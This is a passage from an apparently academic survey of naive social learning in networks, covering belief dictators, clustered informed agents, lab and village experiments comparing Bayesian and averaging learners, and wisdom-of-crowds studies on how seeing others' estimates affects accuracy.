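A network can therefore be wise when everyone has a signal and still lose nearly all the available information when few people do. Banerjee and colleagues construct an extreme case. A tree grows from a central person, branching r times, and the tips of its branches connect like spokes to a huge ring around it. For r = 20, the ring has about ten billion people, the spokes are about 3,300 people apart, and news can travel between any two spokes through the centre in 42 steps. Nobody has more than three neighbours,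 so no one would have significant influence if everyone had a signal.

When a few seeds are placed at random, they almost certainly all fall on the ring. The opinion of the seed closest to a spoke reaches the centre first, and 42 steps later it comes out of every other spoke, usually while the rival opinions are still on their way to theirs. That seed's territory is therefore nearly the whole network. Banerjee and colleagues call this seed a belief dictator and prove that its expected influence approaches 1 as r grows.

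They also show that such networks are unusual. In random networks where people link mainly to those near them, with or without some long-distance shortcuts, the expected error variance of the consensus is at most a constant times σ²/k, where k is the number of seeds. Doubling the number of seeds therefore halves this bound, although the constant could be large.

"Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents" simulated the process on the household networks of 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. The average village had 216 households, each with about 10 links, and two households were typically fewer than three steps apart. The simulations placed between 2 and 30 signals at random and compared the variance of the final opinion with that of a plain average of the same signals. On average, 22.4 per cent of the signals were in effect lost. With four signals, a quarter of the villages lost at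 least 26.4 per cent and a quarter lost at most 16.5 per cent.

It isn't clear that uninformed people explain the size of this figure. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, a village with the average number of links and the average spread around it would lose about 24 per cent of its information even if every household had a signal. With 216 signals, that loss would still leave plenty of information, but a village that started with four would be left with the equivalent of about three.

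Villages did better when their territories were more equal. For two seeds, the sum of squared territory shares clearly predicted the loss, while neither inequality in people's numbers of links nor the second eigenvalue did.

### When the informed are neighbours

Organisations that introduce something new often start with model farmers or opinion leaders, who tend to know one another. Banerjee and colleagues show that starting with such a cluster can waste much of what its members know. Those in the middle have only informed neighbours, so nobody adopts their opinions, and only those on the edge have uninformed people to persuade.

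On a large ring with R small, evenly spaced clusters in which everybody is informed, the error variance approaches σ²/(2R). Each cluster counts as two signals, one from either edge, so twenty informed people in two clusters count as only four signals. In another of the paper's examples, eight seeds sit in two clusters on a ring of 300, three with a signal of 1 and five with a signal of 0. The plain average of their signals is 0.375, but the consensus is 0.74 because the seeds on the edges mostly have ones. When the two clusters are close together, only the two outermost seeds matter much, and the consensus is 0.97.

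The loss was smaller in the villages, where networks are much less like rings. With 20 seeds drawn from three neighbourhoods, 34.4 per cent of the signals were lost, leaving about 13. This is only roughly comparable with the 22.4 per cent figure, which is an average over different numbers of seeds.

Informed people who are clustered together pool their knowledge, but those on the edge of the cluster pass their initial opinions to their neighbours before discussion can improve them. Banerjee and colleagues therefore advise spreading the signals out.

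### Passing on confidence

Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan (2018), in *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, argue that clustering is harmful only because people in that model cannot say how sure they are. Someone who has just heard a rumour gets as much weight as someone who has consulted ten experts. In their own model, people pass on a probability distribution, which in the simplest case is an opinion and a confidence, measured as a precision. Each person combines the distributions she hears by Bayes' rule, as though they were independent. If her opinion is 70 with a confidence of 1 and she hears 60 with a confidence of 3, she moves to 62.5 with a confidence of 4.

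Everyone then approaches the same opinion,

(v_1τ_1μ_1 + … + v_nτ_nμ_n) / (v_1τ_1 + … + v_nτ_n),

where μ_i is person i's first opinion, τ_i the confidence attached to it and v_i the person's eigenvector centrality, in the usual version that does not scale the links. Uninformed people have a confidence of zero and drop out. The formula contains nothing about who stands next to whom among the informed, so clustering as such loses no information. On the ring of 300, where everyone is equally central, the consensus would be 0.375 in both arrangements. When the seeds in the middle of a cluster persuade those on the edge, the edge seeds' confidence rises too, and their later, better opinions outweigh the first ones they sent out.

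This rule also reduces the influence of hubs. If all 100 people in Hana's network had equally good signals, her influence would be about 9 per cent instead of 34.

The drawback is that everyone becomes overconfident, because each round counts the same signals again as new evidence. On a ring where people hear themselves and two neighbours, total confidence triples every round, so after ten rounds the group is as sure as if it had 59,000 times its actual evidence. By contrast, Banerjee and colleagues' learners end up with an opinion but can't tell whether it rests on three signals or thirty. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people could pass on the names of the original seeds along with the opinion. This would work for a handful of seeds, but with more there would soon be too many names to remember.

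Passing on confidence would also limit a bot that keeps repeating the same opinion with the same confidence. The others' confidence would soon far exceed the bot's, so its influence would level off short of total control. To regain that control, the bot would have to raise its claimed confidence as fast as theirs grows, and the rule gives people no way to check whether its claim is honest.

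## Do people really learn by averaging?

Hubs, bots and clusters of informed neighbours have the effects described so far only if people revise their opinions roughly by the averaging rule. Experiments can test this, but averaging and Bayesian inference often lead to the same choices. In the first round of a typical experiment, both kinds of learner report their own signal. In the second, both side with the majority of the signals they know about, because first guesses are independent. If everyone hears everyone, nobody has a reason to change their guess after that. The predictions differ only from the third round, and only in networks where people have to infer the signals of others they can't hear.

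### A network that separates the two rules

*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) describes an experiment designed around such networks. One bag holds five blue balls and two yellow ones, and another holds five yellow and two blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and shows each of seven people one ball from it, so each ball points to the right bag with probability 5/7. In every round, all seven guess the bag after seeing their neighbours' earlier guesses. Because people exchange guesses instead of numbers, the naive rule takes a cruder form, in which each person adopts the majority view among their own last guess and their neighbours', and keeps their own in a tie.

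Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, analyse a network similar to one in the experiment. Seven people form three triangles joined at the corners. Kim, Lea and Max all hear one another, as do Max, Nell and Oto, and Oto, Pia and Ravi. Suppose Kim, Lea and Max see yellow balls and the other four see blue ones, so blue is the best guess.

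| Bayesian guesses | Kim and Lea | Max | Nell | Oto, Pia and Ravi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | yellow | yellow | blue | blue |
| Round 3 | yellow | yellow | yellow | blue |
| Round 4 | yellow | blue | blue | blue |
| Round 5 | blue | blue | blue | blue |

Naive learners would repeat the guesses in the first row forever. Max counts three yellow guesses, including his own, against two blue ones, and Kim and Lea hear only yellow guesses.

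Bayesian agents start to change their guesses in round 3. Nell notices that Max kept to yellow in round 2 although he had heard two blue guesses, so Kim and Lea must both have seen yellow. She now knows of three yellow balls and two blue ones. From Oto's second guess she can infer only that at least one of Pia and Ravi saw blue. Yellow is then slightly more likely, with probability 4/7, so she switches to yellow, the wrong answer. Oto can make the same inference about Kim and Lea, and he hears Pia and Ravi directly, so he knows all seven signals and stays with blue. He would have switched if either Pia or Ravi had seen yellow, so in round 4 Max and Nell conclude that both saw blue and switch to blue themselves. Kim and Lea copy Max a round later.

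Kim, Lea and Max form what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a group in which every member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Once the members of a naive clan agree, nobody outside can ever change their minds.

### Villagers and students

Chandrasekhar and colleagues ran the experiment in 2011 with 665 people from 19 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, and in 2017 with 350 undergraduates at ITAM, a selective university in Mexico City. Each group of seven played on three networks, for six rounds on average. Participants had a map of the network and a record of their neighbours' past guesses, so they did not have to remember either. They earned money if a randomly chosen guess was right.

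The table shows how often people departed from the Bayesian prediction in the cases that could reveal it.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stayed with a wrong answer that Bayesians would have dropped | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone like Kim failed to copy someone like Max, who hears everyone she hears and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Someone like Max reacted to the later guesses of someone like Kim, who could tell him nothing new | 93.1% | 61.4% |
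| Someone who could already work out the majority of the signals switched when averaging called for it | 94.5% | 60.0% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than the others because their Bayesian prediction assumes that everyone is Bayesian and knows that everyone else is. A Bayesian Kim who suspected Max of averaging might be right not to copy him. The last two rows don't depend on what people believe about one another. The comment by Agranov and her co-authors also narrows the cases in which copying is optimal. Nell, for example, has two neighbours who each hear more than she does, and automatically copying either could mislead her. This correction affects one position in the experiment and doesn't change any of the results.

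Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated which mixture of Bayesians and averagers best explained the whole sequence of guesses, allowing for mistakes about 13 per cent of the time. The best fit was 10 per cent Bayesian among the villagers and 50 per cent among the students. These estimates are rough, since two standard errors either side give a range of zero to 36 per cent for the villagers and 13 to 87 per cent for the students. The samples also differed in schooling, country and year, so the comparison cannot show what makes people better at allowing for repetition.

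### Why exchanging guesses makes naivety worse

If the seven people exchanged numbers, Max would move part of the way towards Nell and Oto, and this would affect Kim and Lea a round later. Yes-or-no guesses would not show this movement. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that in large societies where nobody has more than some fixed number of links, averagers who exchange exact numbers converge on the truth, and so do Bayesians who exchange guesses. But if people exchange guesses, a fixed share of them are naive, and a fixed share belong to small clans, some people stay wrong for ever.

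The proof needs only the chance that everyone in a clan of k people is naive and starts with the wrong signal, which is

[(1 − π)(1 − p)]ᵏ,

where π is the share of Bayesians and p the chance that a signal is right. For a triangle of villagers, with π = 0.1 and p = 5/7, this is about 1.7 per cent, and it does not shrink as the society grows. Clans are common wherever people's friends tend to be friends with one another.

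Real villages could do much worse than this minimum. Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in their *Supplement to "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, simulated the rule on the 75 village networks that Banerjee and colleagues also used, with everyone naive and signals right 60 per cent of the time. On average, 20 to 25 per cent of households ended up stuck on the wrong answer, down from 40 per cent at the start, but in the worst village more than 45 per cent did. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, nearly every village would have reached the right answer if households had exchanged exact numbers.

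### Behaviour that neither rule explains

*Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reports that a Bayesian model that allows for mistakes fits the experiments of Choi, Gale and Kariv well. In those experiments, three people had signals that were right two times in three. The evidence from larger groups is less clear.

Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, put groups of seven people in a star, circle or kite-shaped network and gave exactly four of them the correct signal. They also varied how much participants knew about the network. This knowledge changed the share of correct guesses, although a naive learner would use only the neighbours' last guesses. The naive model matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian one, but each predicted only 25 to 30 per cent of the opinions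 that groups agreed on.

Grimm and Mengel found that people did discount neighbours whose information overlapped, though more crudely than a Bayesian would. In the rule that fitted best, people whose neighbours are linked to one another give more weight to their own signals and less to all neighbours equally. Banerjee and colleagues read the laboratory evidence as favouring averaging over Bayesian inference. That is a fair comparison, but the better of two models can still predict most group outcomes wrongly.

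In a 2026 experiment, Agranov and her co-authors placed 18 people in each of seven kinds of network, gave them signals that were right 70 per cent of the time, and let them guess until nobody had changed their answer for three rounds. Under both models, people in round 2 should join the majority of the guesses they have seen, but those in the minority too often kept their own. They switched more often when the majority was larger. In round 3, people too rarely copied a neighbour who was better informed than they were and than anyone else they heard from.

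One of the networks had nine people who all heard one another, and one of the nine was also the only contact of nine others. In some sessions this central person received no signal, and everyone knew it. The group did better in those sessions, although removing information from the best-connected person would never help a group of Bayesians. More than 70 per cent of the mistakes that central people had made when their first guess was in the minority disappeared, and the others copied them more readily. The reason may be that someone without a signal has no first guess to stick to, so others can trust that their second guess reflects what the neighbours said.

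Neither model explained the results, even with added noise, extra weight on one's own opinion or a mixture of both types. This also weakens part of the evidence from the villagers, because a triangle that stays with its first answer looks the same whether its members follow the majority or are just reluctant to change their minds. The cases where villagers switched when they had no reason to are better evidence of averaging.

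Reluctance to change opinions is by itself compatible with the theory of influence. If everyone cuts the weight they give to others by the same factor, opinions take longer to settle, but nobody's influence changes, because influence is centrality divided by susceptibility and the common factor cancels. When people exchange guesses, though, a reluctant person at the centre of the network may never pass on what the others know.

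### Does influence go to those who are heard or those who listen?

Experiments in which people exchange numbers can estimate influence weights directly. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) gave four people numerical signals and let them communicate repeatedly. They found that people had more influence when many others heard them, as persuasion bias implies, but also when they heard many others. This could be sensible, because after one round the opinion of someone who hears three others rests on four signals and deserves more weight than that of someone who hears nobody.

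Brandts and colleagues could explain their results without this second effect. Their groups of four estimated four numbers in turn, over 16 periods each, and participants lost money in proportion to the square of their error. In a circle, where averaging gives everyone equal influence, estimates moved towards equal weights. In the unbalanced network described earlier, the estimated influence weights came close to those that averaging predicts once participants had some experience.

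Brandts and colleagues then ran new sessions on Corazzini and colleagues' unbalanced network, and the results again fitted plain averaging. They also applied the rival model, with its published estimates, to their own network, where it did worse. This evidence suggests that influence goes mainly to people others listen to, although the two teams' conflicting results on the same network remain unexplained. Averaging seems to do best in this setting, with few people, exact numbers and many rounds.

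### When people can say where they heard it

In most of these experiments people could report only a guess or a number, but in ordinary conversation they can also say who told them. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015), in *Treasure Hunt*, tested the effect of this with 789 students at an American university. The students answered three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. Each student received a suggested answer to each question and knew that most participants had received the correct one. They had four days to talk to anyone they liked, and reported whom they had talked to. Those who got all three answers right won cinema tickets.

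The suggestions were right 55 per cent of the time, and the final answers 61.3 per cent. Students with at least one reported conversation improved by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the others. A signal from someone a student had talked to counted for about 40 per cent as much as the student's own, and a signal from one of that person's other conversation partners for about 10 per cent. Signals from people more than two steps away had no clear effect.

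If people double count, a signal that can reach them by more routes should influence them more. This held for signals from people two steps away but not for signals from direct conversation partners. Mobius and colleagues explain the difference by imperfect transmission. If each go-between passes a signal on with probability 1/4, a signal with one route arrives 25 per cent of the time, and a signal with two routes arrives at least once 44 per cent of the time. More routes therefore make people more likely to hear the signal at all, even if nobody counts it twice. A direct partner's signal arrives anyway, so extra routes don't make it more likely to be heard.

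Their model has a parameter that is 0 if people always take a signal's source into account and 1 if they double count signals as naive learners do. The estimate was close to zero and precise enough to reject the naive model. It describes the overall pattern of answers rather than how often individuals avoided the mistake, but it suggests there was little double counting.

The result is the best evidence against treating naive learning as a fixed habit. People who can name their sources may not need any sophisticated inference to avoid counting them twice. The result is weaker evidence about long discussions. Signals rarely travelled more than two steps, so they seldom returned to the people who started them, and the students had little repetition to allow for. The majority of all the suggestions was right on every question, so the students lost far more by not hearing signals than they could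 have lost by double counting. Mobius and colleagues suggest that the bias toward double counting may be strongest on the topics people discuss most, and leave open how many topics get that much discussion.

### Naive learners who speak only once

Customers choosing a product and doctors adopting a treatment often act once, after seeing what some earlier people did. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* models people who speak in turn. Each person receives a private signal, hears some of the earlier speakers, and then states how likely one of two answers is. Naive people believe that every earlier speaker relied on a private signal alone, so they add up the opinions they hear as if each were independent evidence.

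Suppose everyone hears all earlier speakers. The second person counts the first signal once. The third counts it twice, because it also shaped the second person's opinion. The fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. In a long line, the first signal ends up with half of the total weight, the second with a quarter and the third with an eighth. The effective number of independent opinions is

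1/(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 3,

so, with normally distributed signals, the millionth person does no better than someone who has seen three signals and weighed them correctly.

People learn better when they pay less attention to others. If everyone gives each earlier opinion a weight q instead of 1, the weights on successive signals fall off more slowly and the effective number of independent signals becomes (q + 2)/q, which is about 3.7 for q = 3/4 and 9 for q = 1/4. Denser networks are therefore more likely to settle on the wrong answer. For a similar reason, a society split into two groups is more likely to be wrong when the groups are less segregated, but among people who average repeatedly, homophily only delays agreement.

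Dasaratha and He tested the effect of network density with sequences of 40 people, who each guessed which of two answers was true. In 130 sequences, each person had a 25 per cent chance of seeing each earlier guess, and in another 130 the chance was 75 per cent. The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare the accuracy of the last eight people. Compared with people who saw no one else's guess, these eight were right 12.6 per cent more often in the sparse networks and 5.7 per cent more often in the dense ones. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty.

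Sparse networks did better at the end, but early speakers did better in dense ones, so density made no clear difference to the average accuracy of all 40 people. Early speakers in dense networks had more guesses to learn from, and those guesses still contained little repetition. The Bayesian model cannot explain the sparse networks' advantage at the end, but a mixture of naive people and people who ignore everyone else could.

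### How many people have to be naive?

When people exchange exact numbers, the averaging model's long-run predictions may hold only if almost everyone is naive. In Mueller-Frank's result, one Bayesian in a strongly connected group is enough to bring everybody, including the averagers, to the best estimate. If one villager in ten is Bayesian, a random group of seven has no Bayesian 48 per cent of the time. If half of the students are Bayesian, the figure is less than 1 per cent. Taken literally, this means the averaging model would be a fair guide for about half of the village groups and almost none of the student groups.

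However, that result assumes the Bayesian knows a great deal, including everyone's links and weights. A participant with a map of seven people might know this much, but a villager among a thousand could not. Averaging may therefore describe a large population better than a small group, even if both have the same share of Bayesians.

When people exchange only guesses, naive learners can do lasting harm even if they are a minority, because three naive learners who form a triangle can get stuck on a wrong guess forever. All three members of a triangle are naive 73 per cent of the time if a tenth of the population is Bayesian, and 12.5 per cent of the time if half is. The larger Bayesian share therefore makes stuck triangles about six times rarer, but some remain however large the society becomes.

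## Do real groups become more accurate when members see each other's estimates?

Researchers can test whether a group gets closer to the truth after its members see one another's estimates, even without knowing exactly how individuals revise them. Two well-known experiments of this kind seem to have opposite results.

### Groups of twelve and groups of forty

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and its number of murders in 2006. The students were split into 12 groups of 12, and each student gave five estimates in a row for each question. They earned money for every estimate within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer ones. Between estimates, members saw their group's average on two of the questions, everyone's estimates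 on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

Some students guessed far too high, so Lorenz and colleagues used a log scale, on which a guess of ten times the truth is as wrong as a guess of a tenth of it. They measured the group's error as the squared distance between its average and the truth on this scale. When students saw other people's estimates, the spread shrank sharply and the students became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly.

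The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Lorenz and colleagues scored a group 6 if the truth lay between the sixth and seventh of its twelve sorted estimates, and 0 if it lay outside the range. Groups that saw others' estimates scored about one point lower. This matters to anyone who uses the range of a panel's opinions to judge where the truth might lie. The score is a poor measure of accuracy, though, since a group that agrees on 61 when the truth is 60 scores 0.

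Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with 1,360 people recruited online. In groups of 40, people estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person gave an estimate alone, then revised it twice, each time after seeing the average estimate of their neighbours in the network. In 13 groups, everyone had four neighbours. Another 13 groups formed a star, in which one randomly chosen person saw the average of the other 39, who saw only that person's estimate. Eight control groups revised twice without seeing anyone else's estimates. Each group answered four or five questions.

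The table gives distances from the truth in standard deviations of people's first estimates.

| | Before | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each: error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Four neighbours each: error of the group's median | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Four neighbours each: average member's error | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Four neighbours each: spread of estimates | 0.96 | 0.55 |
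| Star, centre pulls towards the truth: error of the mean | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, centre pulls away from the truth: error of the mean | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control: error of the mean | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the groups where each member had four neighbours, the mean became more accurate in 12 of 13 cases. The star networks neither improved nor worsened reliably, because the result depended on the central person's first estimate. The central person pulled the group towards the truth in 30 of the 57 estimates and away from it in 27. The gap between the central person's first estimate and the group's correlated at 0.92 with the change in the group's mean.

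The averaging rule implies about this much dominance. People who moved part of the way towards what they saw kept an average weight of 0.63 on their own estimate at the first revision and 0.74 at the second. If everyone in a star used these weights, the central person's first estimate would make up about 44 per cent of the group's mean after two revisions. That mean would draw on 40 first estimates but be only about as precise as the average of five independent ones.

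### What the two experiments agree on

Becker (2018), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the 2017 paper, uses simulations based on the Zurich experiment's published data to argue that the experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Lorenz and colleagues do note that the group's error fell slightly, mainly when students saw the average. The average on the screen was usually above the truth, while most students' estimates were below it, so moving towards the average brought them closer to the truth.

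The larger part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as accuracy. For any set of estimates,

average squared error of the members = squared error of the mean + variance of the estimates.

The two kinds of error can move in opposite directions, as the example of Ann, Ben and Cal shows. Their first opinions were 42, 72 and 66, and the truth was 60.

| | Squared error of the mean | Variance | Average squared error of the members |
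|---|---|---|---|
| First opinions | 0 | 168 | 168 |
| After round 1 | 4 | 26 | 30 |

Their mean went from exactly right to 2 too high, but the typical member became far more accurate. When people's estimates become more alike, the members' average squared error always falls by more, or rises by less, than the mean's squared error. It rises only if the mean's squared error rises by more than the variance of the estimates falls.

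According to Becker, Farrell re-analysed the Zurich data in 2011 and found that the individual students had become more accurate. So in both experiments, the estimates of people who saw others' estimates became more alike and, on average, more accurate. The students' extra confidence was therefore partly justified. Researchers still dispute whether the group's mean estimate also improves, and Becker and colleagues found that it improved by only 0.08 standard deviations.

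Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, re-analysed 2,236 trials from six experiments, including these two. The spread of estimates shrank in 90 per cent of the trials. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, or when people talked freely, those who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose mean estimate got worse. In star networks whose mean estimate got worse, those who revised were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

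The most accurate quarter of participants benefited as often as the rest. Pilgrim and Becker judged each person's accuracy by their answers to other questions, so that a lucky first guess would not count as skill. They acknowledge that quarters are a coarse division and could hide a few real experts who became less accurate after seeing others' estimates.

Which error matters depends on who will use the estimates. A firm that wants one forecast from a panel needs the panel's mean to be accurate, and letting the members confer does little to improve it. Doctors who each choose a dose for their own patients need their individual estimates to be accurate, and there is strong evidence that comparing estimates helps with that.

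### Accurate people revise less

If all 40 people had equal influence, the mean would not move. Becker and colleagues attribute its improvement to differences in how much people revise their estimates. Those who revise less have more influence, so if they are also more accurate, the mean moves towards the truth.

Across 4,340 estimates, people with larger initial errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. Part of this is trivial, since someone far from the truth is usually also far from the neighbours' estimates and can move further towards them. When Becker and colleagues held the distance from the neighbours' estimates constant, the correlation fell to 0.25, which accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the size of revisions.

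A weak relation can be enough. Suppose the truth is 70, the group's mean is 50, and two people are at 40 and 60. If the more accurate one moves down by 2 and the other up by 6, their average rises from 50 to 52. Pilgrim and Becker give the general formula for the averaging rule. The mean moves, in standard deviations of the first estimates, by

c × r,

where c is the standard deviation of the influence weights divided by their average, and r is the correlation between a person's influence and how far above or below the truth he or she started. A shift of 0.08 needs a correlation of only 0.16 if c is 0.5. The relation can also be too strong, since a group that defers too much to its most accurate member can pass the truth and end up further away on the other side.

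In the groups with four neighbours each, the error of the mean shrank most on questions where accurate people most resisted revising their estimates, with a correlation of −0.71 over 59 estimates. This correlation partly reflects arithmetic, which weakens its support for the explanation. When people on the truth's side of the mean revise less than those on the other side, the mean has to move towards the truth, as it does in the example. Accurate people also resisted more, on average, in all 13 of these groups, which is more informative, and the strength of the relation ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. In the star networks, their resistance made no clear difference to the outcome because the central person's estimate outweighed it.

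The people who resisted were not all-round experts, since accuracy on one question had a correlation of only about 0.04 with accuracy on another. But individuals tended to revise less on the questions where they were closer to the truth, which suggests that people have some sense of when their estimates are good.

Older evidence supports this. Tian and colleagues cite research on expert panels in which "holdouts", who kept their estimates, were more accurate than both "swingers", who changed theirs, and the group as a whole. Madirolas and de Polavieja found the same pattern in the Zurich data. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015), they propose that an organiser use this pattern by letting people influence one another only to see who resists.

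In Becker's simulations, the mean estimate does not change if resistance to influence is unrelated to accuracy, but it gets worse if inaccurate people resist more. This is a risk when a question has a tempting wrong answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports that people often gave wrong answers to such questions confidently, and that social influence made this worse. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) points out that traits such as intellectual humility may also change how much weight people give their own estimates. These traits are not necessarily related to accuracy.

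### Mean, median or majority

Whether a crowd counts as wise can depend on which average is used, even before anyone has talked. Lorenz and colleagues compared three averages of their students' first estimates. One was the geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting the result back.

| Question | Truth | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
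| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21 per cent of cases, while the geometric mean was closer in 77 per cent. A few enormous guesses can pull the ordinary mean far from the truth. Some students typed in absurdly large numbers to see how much they could change the figure on everyone's screen, and Lorenz and colleagues removed those estimates from the analysis.

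This is a problem for the theory of naive learning. Its learners average the numbers themselves, so they move toward something like the third column. The standard model assumes those values are close to the truth, but on questions like these they aren't. A group whose members all had equal influence would settle on a population density fourteen times too high. Learners who averaged orders of magnitude would do much better.

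The median can improve even if members cannot tell who is accurate. As people converge, the median moves towards the mean, which helps whenever the mean and the truth are on the same side of the median. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, they were on the same side for 21 of the 24 estimates of counts and prices in the four-neighbour groups, and for 18 of 35 estimates of percentages, where guesses cannot exceed 100. Whether the median improves therefore depends partly on the kind of question. The improved mean is better evidence that the group used its members' knowledge.

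A group's vote can become less accurate even when its mean and median estimates both become more accurate. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) proves this for people who exchange numerical estimates and then choose between two options. Suppose five people estimate a cost whose true value is 60, then vote on whether it exceeds 58. Their initial estimates are 10, 55, 70, 70 and 70, so the vote would be three to two for the right answer. Their influence weights are 15, 25, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, so the more accurate people have more influence. After exchanging estimates, they all settle at 57.25. The mean's error falls from 5 to 2.75 and the median's from 10 to 2.75, but the vote is now unanimous for the wrong answer.

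### When a dominant member helps

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argues that the value of influence depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) combine the two ideas in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* and conclude that no single network structure is best for every question.

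Suppose nine people guess 100, which is correct, and one guesses 1,100, so the mean is 200. A randomly chosen member then gets a third of the influence, and the other two thirds are split equally among all ten people. Nine times out of ten, the chosen member is someone who guessed 100, and the group ends at about 167, which is closer to the truth than 200. One time in ten, it is the person who guessed 1,100, and the group ends at 500.

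Almaatouq and colleagues tested the idea on four earlier experiments, including the same two, with 2,885 people in 99 groups. For each question they measured whether a distribution with a long upper tail fitted the first estimates better than a symmetrical one. More centralised influence was associated with a smaller error on the questions where it did, which were the majority, and with a larger error on the rest.

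The conclusion depends on how one measures success. Their model measures how often a centralised group beats an equal one, which in the example is 90 per cent of the time. But the centralised group's expected squared error is 20,000, compared with 10,000 for the plain mean, because its rare failures are so large. If everyone's first estimate comes from the same distribution and the dominant person is chosen at random, concentrating influence can never reduce the expected squared error. A group that can tolerate an occasional very large error might accept a dominant member, but a safety committee should not.

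The analysis also treats every group as more centralised after its members exchange estimates, on the grounds that some members always turn out to be more persuasive or stubborn. A simpler explanation for the improvement on lopsided questions could be that people with wild guesses revise them heavily after seeing everyone else's, which would lower the mean whoever had the most influence.

### Like-minded groups and changing networks

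Groups of like-minded people seem the least likely to gain from comparing estimates. Becker, Porter and Centola tested this in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), using factual questions that Republicans and Democrats tend to answer differently, such as what the unemployment rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The two web experiments had 2,240 participants, according to the news site Inverse. Each group contained only Republicans or only Democrats. People answered, saw the average answer of others in their group, and could then revise their own.

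The groups became more accurate, and the two parties' beliefs moved closer together, although no Republican ever saw a Democrat's estimate. Plain averaging cannot explain this, because with complete homophily and equal influence inside each group, neither party's mean would change. Both means can approach the truth, and therefore each other, if the more accurate members of each party give less weight to others' estimates.

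The result is reassuring for people who exchange numerical estimates in a setting that encourages accuracy. Partisans who trade arguments, or who want to show loyalty, may behave differently. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* (2025) mentions later studies in which networks whose members had equal numbers of links reduced biases about climate change, immigration and the risks of smoking, as well as race and gender bias in clinical decisions.

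In all these experiments the researchers fixed who saw whose estimates. In 2020 Almaatouq and another group of colleagues studied networks that can change while people learn who performs well. According to Tian and colleagues, collective estimates were more accurate when the network was adaptable and people got feedback. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* adds that such networks amplify the influence of high performers. In Golub and Jackson's model the trust matrix never changes, so high performers cannot gain influence in this way.

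Feedback of this kind can help only if people who do well on one question tend to do well on the next. Performance was hardly consistent across Becker and colleagues' questions about sweets, calories and hats, so a group whose members formed new ties to the early top performers would mostly have been following people who had been lucky. Past success should be a much better guide on a long run of similar tasks.

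### Numbers or conversation

Most of these groups exchanged only numbers. Whether people see all the numbers or only an average seems to matter little, since Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found similar gains in accuracy either way. Conversation may improve accuracy more. Becker describes a 1973 experiment in which Gustafson and colleagues found that discussion improved estimates and written feedback did not, though he suspects the experiment was too small to detect the benefit of feedback.

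*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had language models estimate the number of disks in a jar. Seeing one another's numbers helped a little and deliberating helped much more, which the paper says mirrors results with people. A likely reason is that an argument can give the listener new evidence, while a number only shows someone's conclusion.

### Beyond forty people

Becker and colleagues compared the two extremes of centralisation, a star and a network where everyone has the same number of links, and simulated the cases in between. They stopped after two revisions, when more than half of the original spread of estimates remained, so the theory's influence weights for a final consensus are still an extrapolation. More rounds might not have brought much more agreement. In the groups of six in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, the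 median individual error on one task fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after people first saw others' estimates, and then only to 9.8.

Nobody in the star networks knew that they were at the centre, or that the number on the screen came from one person instead of many. This allows a clean test of the network's shape, but people in a village or a company usually know who the prominent people are. They may defer to those people more than the averaging rule implies, or discount what they have already heard from them.

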